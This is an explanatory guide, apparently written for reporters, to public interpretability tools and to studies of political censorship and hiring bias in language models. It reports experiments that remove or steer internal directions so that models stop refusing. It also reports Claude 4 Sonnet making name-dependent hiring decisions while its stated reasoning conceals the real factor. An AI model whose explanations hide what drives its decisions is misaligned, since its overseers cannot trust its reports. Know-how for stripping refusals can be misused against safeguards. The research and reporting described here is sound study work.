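Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that it later became a role-playing game in which players labelled neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on researchers, and the site still uses their vocabulary. Visitors have to know, for instance, that a "latent" is a feature and that "auto-interp"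 means automatic labelling.

At the end of November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models and let users search 50 million features. Users can search their labels by meaning, or enter a text to see which features it activates most. Each feature's page shows the passages that activate it most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely and how often it is active, and has a box for testing the feature on a new sentence.

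Another page draws an attribution graph for the user's prompt. Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, added scores that fall when unlabelled error nodes carry more of the computation. It also added a "Remix" button for changing the prompt and drawing a new graph, so users can quickly check whether the graph responds to a detail that should matter. The graphs mostly cover small models, such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, introduced a version for Qwen3 1.7B that also traces attention, which the usual graphs don't explain.

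The lens page covers larger models. By July 2026, Neuronpedia had fitted Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The NLA page offers two NLAs that Anthropic trained, one for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. By default, programs can request up to 120 descriptions an hour from them, each covering up to 16 tokens.

### A steering session, click by click

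Suppose somebody wants to try steering on a question with nothing at stake, such as "How do I boil an egg?", using a feature for cats. With Neuronpedia's instructions, the session goes like this:

1. Open the page of a chat model that supports steering, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and search its feature labels for "cats".
2. Click a result and read the passages that activate the feature most. Then type a sentence about dogs into the test box, to see whether the feature responds to pets in general.
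3. Click "Steer" next to the test box.
4. Set the strength with the slider. A positive strength adds the feature and a negative one removes it.
5. Under "Advanced Settings", set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Enter a seed by hand and write it down.
6. Type the question into the box at the bottom. The ordinary model replies on the left and the steered model on the right.
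7. Click "Share" to save the chat and get a link to it.

The user now has two replies to the same question, the settings that produced them and a link to send to a colleague. If only the right-hand reply mentions cats, then adding this feature can make this model write about cats. To run the usual control tests, the user can click "Reset" and repeat the session with an unrelated feature at the same strength, then ask the unsteered model to mention cats.

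Reading an NLA description takes fewer steps. On the page that Neuronpedia built with Anthropic, the user picks Gemma or Llama, loads a demonstration or chooses "Free Chat", sends a message and selects tokens to explain. The user can also edit the model's reply, for example by changing "cat" to "dog", and see whether the description changes. Some Llama demonstrations have confident names, such as "Detect Deception" and "Injection Attack". A line at the bottom of the screen warns that the explanations can be incorrect.

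### Other interfaces

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research computing service that Northeastern University developed with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois (*The Fabric*). According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the service offers Llama 3.1 405B. That model has nearly six times as many weights as the largest Llama on Neuronpedia. In October 2025, NDIF opened a browser interface called Workbench as a public beta and advertised it as a way to explore a model of that size without writing code. A later conference abstract, *NDIF*, describes Workbench as a tool for quick exploration and teaching, and points researchers to a code package called NNsight for recording and changing activations in detail.

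NDIF is free, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator with one, so a newsroom outside the US would have to find a partner. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* likewise describes NDIF as a service for US researchers. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European project and notes that many academic institutions lack the computing power to run even open-weight models such as Llama 3 or DeepSeek R1. Few newsrooms are likely to be better equipped.

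Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, is a non-profit research lab. Its founders promised in an open letter to analyse open-weight models in public and release their tools, so that outsiders could check the results. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and visitors to the lab's website can question it. The assistant does a similar job to an activation oracle and needs the same comparison with an ordinary copy of the model.

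Clarity, from the company Guide Labs, looks like a chatbot with an explanation panel. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) show how a user can click part of a reply to see the concepts the model used and the most similar passages in its training data. They asked about the fauna of Africa, searched the concepts for "marine", amplified "Marine Sea Life" and got an answer about fish. The link to training data is unusual, but similarity alone doesn't show that a passage caused the reply.

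In another demonstration, the model described a computer scientist as a man. Plant and Guo suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender-neutral. They say this gives more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but one reworded description is weak evidence for that, because a model could stop using gendered nouns and still rank applicants as before. Clarity also runs only Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents as a model designed to be interpretable, so a reporter can't use Clarity to inspect another company's model.

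*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that runs existing tools for the user. A language model rewrites the user's question as a task, a router picks one of four tools, and the language model explains the result. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks, "Does my model show gender bias in how it answers questions?" and the assistant chooses a tool that feeds standard prompts to the user's model and scores its answers. This is a behavioural audit, but a user could easily mistake it for an inspection of the internals.

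Another of the tools does display the model's attention. But if the user doesn't supply a sentence, the assistant generates one, so the picture may show how the model handles a single made-up example. Prasai and colleagues don't report testing whether the assistant's explanations are correct.

A smaller site, the *Jacobian Lens Playground*, lets visitors chat with Qwen3.6 27B and read its latest reply through the Jacobian lens, the logit lens or the difference between them. Visitors can also add or swap single words in the model's activations.

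| Interface | What it does | Models | User's own prompts | Cost and access | Who runs and funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Feature search, steering, graphs, lenses, NLAs | 43 listed, mostly small or medium | Yes, on models that it runs | Free; sign-in through GitHub, Apple or Google | Johnny Lin and Decode Research; charitable funds and Anthropic |
| NDIF Workbench | Exploration of large models | NDIF's list includes Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B | Yes | Free; account and US affiliation or collaborator | Northeastern University and partners; US National Science Foundation |
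| Transluce's decoder | Answers questions about activations | One trained demonstration | Yes | Public web page | Transluce, a nonprofit |
| Clarity | Concepts, similar training passages, steering | Steerling-8B only | Yes | By invitation | Guide Labs, a company with venture investors |
| KnowThyself | Chat assistant for four tools | GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2 13B and uploads | Yes | Free code, which the user must install | University researchers; partly US National Science Foundation |
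| Jacobian Lens Playground | Lens readings, steering, swaps | Qwen3.6 27B by default | Yes | Public web page | Independent project using Anthropic's code and Neuronpedia's lenses |

Users need to program when no website hosts the model, or when a test needs hundreds of prompts. This can be as simple as typing one command in InterpKit, a tool that Lin and colleagues recommend, to steer a model and compare its replies with and without steering. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library with a website of ready-made explanations for six models. Visitors can click through the explanations without installing anything, and a button beside each one shows the code that produced it. They have to run that code to try a sentence of their own.

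### Is the model in the story available?

None of these sites can show the internals of closed models such as Claude, and many open-weight models are missing too. Of the five Chinese companies whose chatbots Ablove and colleagues tested, only Alibaba and DeepSeek have models on Neuronpedia's list. Of the 43 models listed, 41 have 32 billion weights or fewer. The other two are Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

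A model listed on Neuronpedia may not accept new prompts. In May 2026, visitors to the site's page for Qwen3.5 27B could browse the model's features but could not run their own text through it, only click a button to request this. The site's "Available Resources" page shows which models it can run, so checking it first could save a reporter some time.

The source of the feature dictionary also matters. Qwen Scope, the dictionary on that page, comes from Alibaba, which develops Qwen. There is no sign that Alibaba left anything out, but a reporter investigating censorship in Qwen would do better not to rely on the company's list of concepts. Neuronpedia also hosts David Chanin's and Adam Karvonen's dictionaries for Qwen models, so the reporter can look for the same concept in more than one.

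When two websites give the same reading, that is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the sites often share parts. The Jacobian Lens Playground uses lenses that Neuronpedia fitted, and Neuronpedia runs several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, with NDIF's NNsight software (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). A fault in a shared lens or software package could produce the same wrong reading on both sites.

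### What the host can see

A prompt typed into a hosted page goes to someone else's server. As of April 2025, Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* promised no advertising or third-party trackers, and suggested a throwaway GitHub account for users worried about privacy. It also said that the site exists to collect useful data, and that researchers may receive exports of user contributions, such as labels, without email or IP addresses. The policy didn't mention the prompts people type, so it set no limit on how long the site could keep them.

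This may not matter for a question about eggs, but a series of prompts about one minister could reveal an unpublished story, and a passage from a leaked document could help identify its source. As a precaution, reporters can learn the method on a public page with harmless text, then run sensitive prompts on a computer the newsroom controls. KnowThyself can run locally, and Neuronpedia's fitted lenses can be downloaded from the folder *Jacobian Lens* and used with a viewer on the user's own machine. Both take some technical help to set up. Reporters should also assume that anyone with the link to a shared chat can read it.

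### Will the result still be there next year?

In September 2024, Goodfire opened a standalone chat interface for steering Llama 3 8B with labelled features. It later launched a programming interface, Ember, for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated both. A newspaper that had based a finding on them could no longer send readers there to repeat it.

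Neuronpedia still lists Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, but not its dictionaries for the two smaller models. Other researchers' dictionaries exist for Llama 3.1 8B, but they contain different features, so a feature number from Goodfire's dictionary won't identify the same feature in them.

Before launching its demonstration, which is no longer running, Goodfire removed a significant portion of the features it considered harmful and filtered what users could enter. It offered safety researchers access to the removed features on request. A reporter who searched for a feature about violence might have found nothing because of the company's filtering.

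Results can also change on a site that stays open. In November 2025, Neuronpedia regenerated the labels of many Gemma 2 features with a newer method, so a feature that a reporter had quoted under its old label might now have a different one, even though the feature itself is the same. The feature's number, the name of its dictionary and the exact model version are therefore more useful in a reporter's notes than the label. The site's tools also change often, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists eight rounds of releases between January and early November 2026. Users can download a graph as a file that includes the labels. For steered chats, saving the full replies and settings is safer than relying on a link.

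### Who pays for Neuronpedia, and who could replace it

Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic. In 2025, Lin also thanked OpenAI's Superalignment Team, whose data and code helped start the site. AI companies also supply much of its material. Five of the nine releases featured on its home page in late November 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and two came from Google DeepMind.

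Anthropic's models are not on the site, so its funding creates no obvious conflict of interest in a story about Qwen or Llama. The funding is more likely to influence which methods the public can use. NLAs and Jacobian lenses had prominent pages within weeks of publication, while a critic's null control has no such page. A reporter who uses an Anthropic method through a site that Anthropic helps fund should disclose both facts, especially in a story about one of Anthropic's competitors.

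The best protection against losing the site is its open-source release of March 2025, in which Lin published the code and more than four terabytes of data. Neuronpedia's *Decode* gives their licence as MIT, which lets anyone copy and change them. A university or a group of newsrooms could run a private copy, with its own models and no outside record of its prompts. It would still need the hardware to run them. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.3 70B alone takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Somebody would also have to maintain the copy, and Lin warned at the release that poor documentation was the biggest risk for people trying to use the code.

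## Can internal evidence show that a model was trained to censor or slant a subject?

Political censorship is a good test of internal evidence because many Chinese models have public weights and the events they avoid discussing are well documented. The probe controls described earlier come from Frank's study of nine open-weight models, eight from Chinese developers and one, Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft. Frank also altered some of the models and compared their answers.

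The probes used 24 sensitive questions, each with a matched control, on six subjects, including Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xi Jinping. For the tests of behaviour, Frank wrote 32 sensitive questions, ranging from neutral to provocative, and paired each with a similar question about events elsewhere. Tiananmen, for instance, was paired with Kent State University in Ohio, where National Guard soldiers shot students in 1970.

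### Four levels of evidence

Frank argues that most probe studies stop too early, and ranks the evidence in four levels:

| Level | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probe separates the sensitive prompts it was trained on from the controls | Very little, since almost any two groups can be separated |
| 2 | The probe also recognises a sensitive subject left out of its training | The model represents something that the subjects share |
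| 3 | Removing the probed direction changes the answers | The answers depend on something along that direction |
| 4 | The altered answers go wrong in a particular way | What kind of information the direction carried |

The perfect scores at level 1 are weak evidence, because the food and shuffled-label controls also scored perfectly. The 92% to 100% accuracy on left-out subjects meets level 2, although the concept the subjects share may just be "China".

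Even a sound probe result is weak evidence of censorship. Probes scored 97.9% on both Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They also worked on Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that was not among the main nine and never refused a political question in English.

### What happened when Frank removed the direction

In four models, Frank removed the direction that separated sensitive prompts from controls and asked the sensitive questions again. Frank reports that three of them, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, then gave accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false answers, substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a short period in the 1950s when China's leaders invited criticism.

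The detailed results for the first three models are weaker than that summary. Human raters sorted 32 answers for each condition:

| Answers out of 32 | Nothing removed | Political direction removed | Harmful-request direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented details | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Nearly half the answers were accurate before Frank changed anything, and removing the political direction produced two more. Removing a direction associated with harmful requests, such as questions about hacking, produced slightly more answers that were at least partly factual (25, compared with 24). These numbers don't show that the political direction was preventing accurate answers.

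Frank also writes that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, but most of the models had few refusals to begin with. DeepSeek-R1-7B initially refused two of 48 prompts, and removing irrelevant directions such as formality changed that count by as many as two. Qwen3-8B refused more often. Removing a direction built from Tiananmen prompts alone cut its refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero, but removing one built from eight subjects cut refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

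In the first of these tests, half of the Tiananmen prompts were ones Frank had also used to choose the strength of the intervention. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts, but Qwen3-8B answered all of them even without any intervention, so the repeat could not show that removing the direction eliminates refusals.

A more basic problem is that removing the direction may erase the subject itself. Frank derived the direction from the subject of the prompts, without regard to which ones the model refused. If the activations no longer indicate Tiananmen, nothing is left to trigger a refusal. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. Of 96 answers, only 1% were accurate, while 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% lost the topic and 19% were incoherent.

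Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the event is entangled with its policy of censoring it. Some of the damage may also have come from the strength of the intervention, which made the text incoherent at its highest settings. But removing the harmful-request direction from the same model did not make it give wrong events, so the political direction probably carried information about the subject.

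By Frank's own hierarchy, the study shows that the models share a general concept across sensitive subjects, and that Qwen3-8B's answers depend on the direction. The way those answers failed suggests that the direction represents the topic itself, either alongside a rule about censoring it or instead of one. For the other three models, the evidence that the direction controls censorship is weak.

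In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the individual parts of a model that turn a recognised subject into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, one attention component focused on the politically sensitive word in a prompt, and several later components strengthened a signal towards refusing. Disabling the first component weakened most of the later ones. Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B had a similar arrangement.

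The follow-up separates effects on such internal signals from effects on what the model writes. In an initial test on Phi-4-mini, the model refused all 30 prompts both before and after Frank disabled the triggering component. Disabling 26 components together reduced the refusals to 18. A component can therefore play a measurable role in a mechanism without making a difference that a user would notice.

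### Fewer refusals, more slant

Frank's findings about the models' ordinary answers don't depend on the interventions. Two human raters read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. Some of these answers were given with an irrelevant direction removed, which left the amount of propaganda unchanged. In the main ratings, 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's contained propaganda. GLM-4, also from a Chinese developer, was accurate in 88% of its answers and refused in 12%. Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59% of its answers. The raters agreed well about propaganda but much less about evasion.

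In Alibaba's Qwen family, refusals fell while slant rose. Of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused one, the later Qwen3-8B refused four, and the two newest models, both from the Qwen3.5 series, refused none. The fall from 25% to zero that Frank highlights is therefore a difference of four answers, and it followed a rise from 6%. The average slant score rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00, on a scale where 1 is neutral and 5 repeats the Communist Party's talking points. All the models scored about 1 on the parallel questions about other countries.

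The exact slant scores should be treated with some caution because a Gemini model assigned them and Frank did not check the top scores against human ratings. In a separate comparison, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers evasive, and the human rater agreed on only 14 of those. Gemini also tagged two answers from Qwen3.5-9B as similar to refusals. Still, a reporter who counted only refusals would have rated the newest Qwen models the most open of the family, which is almost certainly wrong. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images. Some of its test images came from China Digital Times, which archives material censored on the Chinese internet.

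Frank's broader survey of 46 models shows that a small test can be badly misleading. Frank measured how much more often each model censored the sensitive questions than the parallel questions. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the gap was 88 percentage points with eight prompts but only 9 with 32. A DeepSeek model's gap fell from 75 to −3, while that of Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to 74. With eight prompts, changing a single answer shifts the result by 12.5 points.

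Small samples also produced misleading measurements inside the models. With eight pairs of prompts, the political and harmful-request directions in Yi-1.5-9B appeared closely aligned, with a similarity of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

Of the 46 models, 38 gave usable results, and four of those had gaps above 20 points. Three were Chinese (ERNIE, Qwen3-8B and a model from Meituan), and the fourth was Amazon's Nova, with a gap of 38 points. Frank ran this survey through an online service, so filters outside the weights may have contributed to some of the gaps.

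### Evidence from other researchers

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a sign of censorship that anyone can see without special tools. They studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering, but on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts they skipped the reasoning 60% to 75% of the time, compared with at most 5% for harmful requests and 3% for harmless ones.

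In 33% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning was missing but the prompt still got an answer with no standard refusal phrase. These answers often followed the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans then found a direction that predicted when a model would skip its reasoning, and used it to steer one model away from skipping. That model then listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship.

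Another of their examples is harder to interpret. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the model first affirmed the one-China principle. With moderate steering it called the question complex, and with stronger steering it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. Taiwan's status is a political dispute, so the last answer is not a hidden fact that the steering uncovered. A reporter who stopped at any one strength could present the resulting answer as the model's "real" view.

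García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus of the company Multiverse Computing tested a larger model, an 80-billion-weight Qwen, on 340 questions about Chinese politics (*Refusal Steering*, 2025). Steering reduced its refusal rate on these questions from 92% to 24%, while it still refused 99% of harmful requests. The judge model also counted deflections and answers that repeated the government's line as refusals. The researchers did not measure whether the new answers were true.

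In a smaller Qwen model, the same method also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 55%, so political censorship and general caution may be hard to separate in that model. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered the large model in the opposite direction, it refused up to 72% of questions about world politics, on subjects such as the European Commission and Britain's health service, compared with 25% normally. Steering can therefore create refusals as well as remove them, and success at either doesn't show how the model was trained.

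The two studies also share some prompts. Willison (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, describes how Leonard Lin spent a weekend testing an earlier Qwen model, and both studies later used the prompt collection from that project. Because the collection consists of questions the earlier model had refused, it is useful for studying refusals but a poor guide to how often a model refuses political questions in general.

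All of these researchers chose the subject before they looked. To avoid that, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a second model to imitate a suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts where the two still differed. A hidden behavior should show up as a difference because the second model never learned it.

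For Qwen2.5, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts, two of which were relevant to political censorship. The ranking scored 0.54 by one measure of difference and 0.30 by another. A random order scores about 0.16 and a perfect one scores 1. This is a promising way to find a lead, although Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few of the prompt groups by hand. A difference on a subject could also mean only that two developers trained their models on different texts about it.

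### An anonymous study of Qwen 3.5

Some of the most detailed claims come from a blogger, s314. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* describes experiments on Qwen3.5-9B run on a consumer graphics card. The blogger reports that three directions in the model together determine its reply. One indicates whether the subject is politically sensitive in China, another whether to refuse, and the third whether to deflect or produce propaganda.

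According to s314, the model has a separate stock response for each kind of subject. It deflects questions about Tiananmen by talking about being an AI assistant, and answers questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang with propaganda. Altering the directions can make the model give facts about Tiananmen, but altering them too much produces denial or propaganda instead. The base model answers accurately on all these subjects when it continues plain text.

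The model also applies its responses to the wrong subjects. When asked whether Kosovo should be recognised as a sovereign nation, it replied that Kosovo is an integral part of China's territory. It refused to describe self-immolation protests during the Arab Spring, apparently because the question resembled one about self-harm.

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, several readers distrusted the post because an AI had evidently written much of it. The author replied that they had used several prompts to turn the raw experimental results into a blog post, and had checked the text against those results. One reader asked how anyone could tell that the model was reasoning in Chinese partway through its layers. The question is fair, because a lens can easily show words that play no part in the answer.

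A reporter can't rely much on the author's assurance, but can test the blog's claims because the model is public. Anyone who downloads it can ask about Kosovo twenty times in an afternoon, and can have the base model continue the opening of an article about Tiananmen. If those results hold, the blog is right about the claims that are easiest to check. Testing the three directions is more work, because a programmer would have to rebuild them from different prompts, remove random directions for comparison and have people rate the answers.

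Work from universities and companies needs the same treatment. Frank published the main study as an independent researcher, and readers can see the weaknesses in its headline claims because the paper includes the counts behind them. Frank has also released the code and data for the follow-up. A reporter can call a named institution, but other people need the published prompts, answers and code to find mistakes.

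### Does the model know the facts?

The easiest claim to support is that a censored model has the information it withholds, and this often needs no internal evidence. Casademunt and colleagues occasionally got correct answers from censored Qwen3 models just by asking repeatedly. In Frank's tests, Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese. These models could not have answered correctly without having the information in some form.

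If a model never states a fact ordinarily but does when steered with a direction built from other subjects, that adds to the evidence of censorship. The fact has to be specific, because a model could guess that "the government suppressed discussion" of many events, but it is much less likely to produce a correct name or date by chance.

Failing to find the facts proves much less. García-Ferrero and colleagues point out that steering can't bring out information that was missing from the training data.

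### Does it withhold them?

To show that a model is withholding facts, a reporter needs evidence that the model contains them and that something regularly keeps them out of its answers. For several Qwen and DeepSeek models, the combined evidence is good. These models state the facts under some conditions and refuse, deflect or repeat official claims under others, and they do this on particular subjects. Internal studies also found that changing a model's activations can change its response, although the studies don't agree on a single mechanism.

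Other explanations remain possible for any individual answer:

- **Training data.** Chinese-language texts about an event may mostly repeat the official account, so a model could reproduce it without suppressing anything. GLM-4's accurate answers in Chinese show that this outcome isn't inevitable, but its developer may have used different texts.
- **Translation.** A question can become vaguer or more accusatory in another language. Six of eight models in Frank's study, including Microsoft's, refused or slanted their answers more in Chinese than in English. A speaker of both languages should check that the two versions really ask the same thing.
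- **General caution.** Phi-4-mini refused only provocative questions about China, while some Chinese models refused even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Asking neutral and hostile versions of each question, with parallels from other countries, can help to separate caution about tone from avoidance of a subject.

Comparing base and chat models can show whether later training is responsible for the censorship or slant, but s314 gave the base model plain text and the chat model a conversation. The format alone can affect how much a censored model reveals, so a fairer test would also give both models the same plain text.

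### Did the developer intend it?

None of Frank's four levels covers how a direction got into the model. An intervention can show that a refusal depends on certain activations, but the same activations could result from a written instruction to censor, cautious human graders, or examples copied from another model.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also acquired its censorship. A company that trained its own model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs could pass on the censorship without intending to, or even noticing. Other effects look accidental. It is hard to believe that anyone at Alibaba wanted Qwen to claim Kosovo for China, or that Amazon set out to protect the Chinese Communist Party from criticism. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may explain its results.

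A political feature inside a model is also weak evidence that its developer meant to slant it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compared the internals of different models, found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the second feature made a model bring up American exceptionalism in answers about other countries. Few people would take that as proof that an American developer had trained it to do so. Cyberey and Evans note that models tend to reflect dominant opinions in their training data even when nobody intends it.

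Some of the behaviour does suggest a decision to train the model this way. Ordinary articles about Tiananmen don't end with a statement about the functions of an AI assistant, so Qwen 3.5's stock deflection very probably came from example conversations or graded answers. Chinese law also provides a motive. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require filtering and set penalties for not doing so. In one case, s314 found that Qwen mentioned the Cybersecurity Law in its reasoning before deflecting a question about Tiananmen. But that reasoning is the model's own account of its behaviour, and such accounts can be unreliable.

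The combined evidence makes deliberate training the most likely explanation for the pattern in Qwen, but most of that evidence comes from outside the weights. A reporter could write that the model holds facts about Tiananmen, usually withholds them, and comes from a company that is legally required to filter such content. The reporter would need a document or a witness before writing that Alibaba told its staff to train the model this way.

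Webb (2026), in an article also called *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, concluded directly from the mechanism the blogger described that the censorship was "an engineered diversion" rather than a learned reluctance added after training. The blog, however, had described behaviour that the model learned on top of facts it already had.

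## Can it show that a model treats groups of people differently?

The most direct test of whether a model discriminates is to give it two inputs that are identical except for a detail that signals a person's group, such as a first name or a pronoun, and compare the outcomes. This test doesn't involve the model's internals, because a claim of discrimination is about the model's decisions. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending out made-up applications under different names.

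### A paired test, with numbers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models. They made pairs of candidate profiles with the same education and work history, one with a distinctively Black American name and the other with a distinctively white one. They then asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview for a real job posting. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it chose only the candidate with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap depends on these split pairs:

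gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Some imbalance would arise by chance, so the result needs a confidence interval, a range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. For paired decisions, a simple 95% interval is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error

Here b and c are the two counts of split pairs and n is the total number of pairs. The standard error is 0.155 points and the interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43, well above zero. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent, but they got the same interval with a method that accounts for this.

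A reporter who tested only 200 pairs might see 8 favour one group and 4 favour the other. The gap would still be 2 percentage points, but the confidence interval would run from about −1.4 to 5.4, so the reporter couldn't tell whether the model favoured either group.

Most of the newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female candidates. In the table's five examples, a positive number means the model favoured white or male candidates. Results marked "unclear" could be due to chance once we allow for the number of models tested.

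| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 (unclear) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 (unclear) | −0.03 (unclear) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, so we can't tell whether other models from that time also favoured white candidates.

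Which group a model favours can also depend on the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The models played either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. One of the five was a DeepSeek model. In the other audit, a DeepSeek model favoured women for phone interviews, though the two studies may have used different versions.

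The paired résumés in the salary study differed in adjectives as well as names, titles and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues varied the adjectives separately from the other details, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. A reporter who changes several details at once can't tell which one mattered. Even a name can suggest a person's income or education as well as race, so it is best to use many names for each group.

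### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

A model can pass a paired test with a simple prompt and fail it with a longer one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave eight models the résumés of information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns. Four were open-weight models from the Gemma and Mistral families, and the others included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

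With a simple prompt, the race gaps were about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 in some combinations of model, setting and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

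The race gap in the Meta setting disappeared when the prompt asked the commercial models to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that passages about diversity on Meta's careers page were causing the gap, but it stayed about the same size after they deleted those passages.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronoun changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted an applicant called Tamika Williams, describing her military computing experience as transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Someone who read only these two explanations would have no reason to suspect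 discrimination. Some of the 63 decisions might have changed on a repeat run with the same name, since models can answer identical requests differently, but chance would not explain why Black and female candidates had an interview rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher.

Gao and colleagues used different prompts and mostly found gaps in the same direction, but much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in both studies, had a race gap of less than half a point when the prompt gave the employer's name and the job title, and at least 6 points when the prompt included Meta's description of its culture. This fits the argument that context matters, although the résumés and instructions also differed. A test that finds no gap with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a hiring product with a long prompt has none.

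### What changing the activations did

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by changing the open-weight models' activations. They took short made-up scenarios that named a person's race or gender or implied it, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave a direction for race and another for gender, apart from some rescaling. While a model read a résumé, the software moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

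h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

This is the ablation formula with one addition, m, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along the direction u. In the toy example with restaurant reviews, u would be (0, 1) and m would be 1.5, so (9, 2) and (6, 1) would become (9, 1.5) and (6, 1.5). The reviews would keep their length but no longer differ in sentiment. Setting the value along u to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

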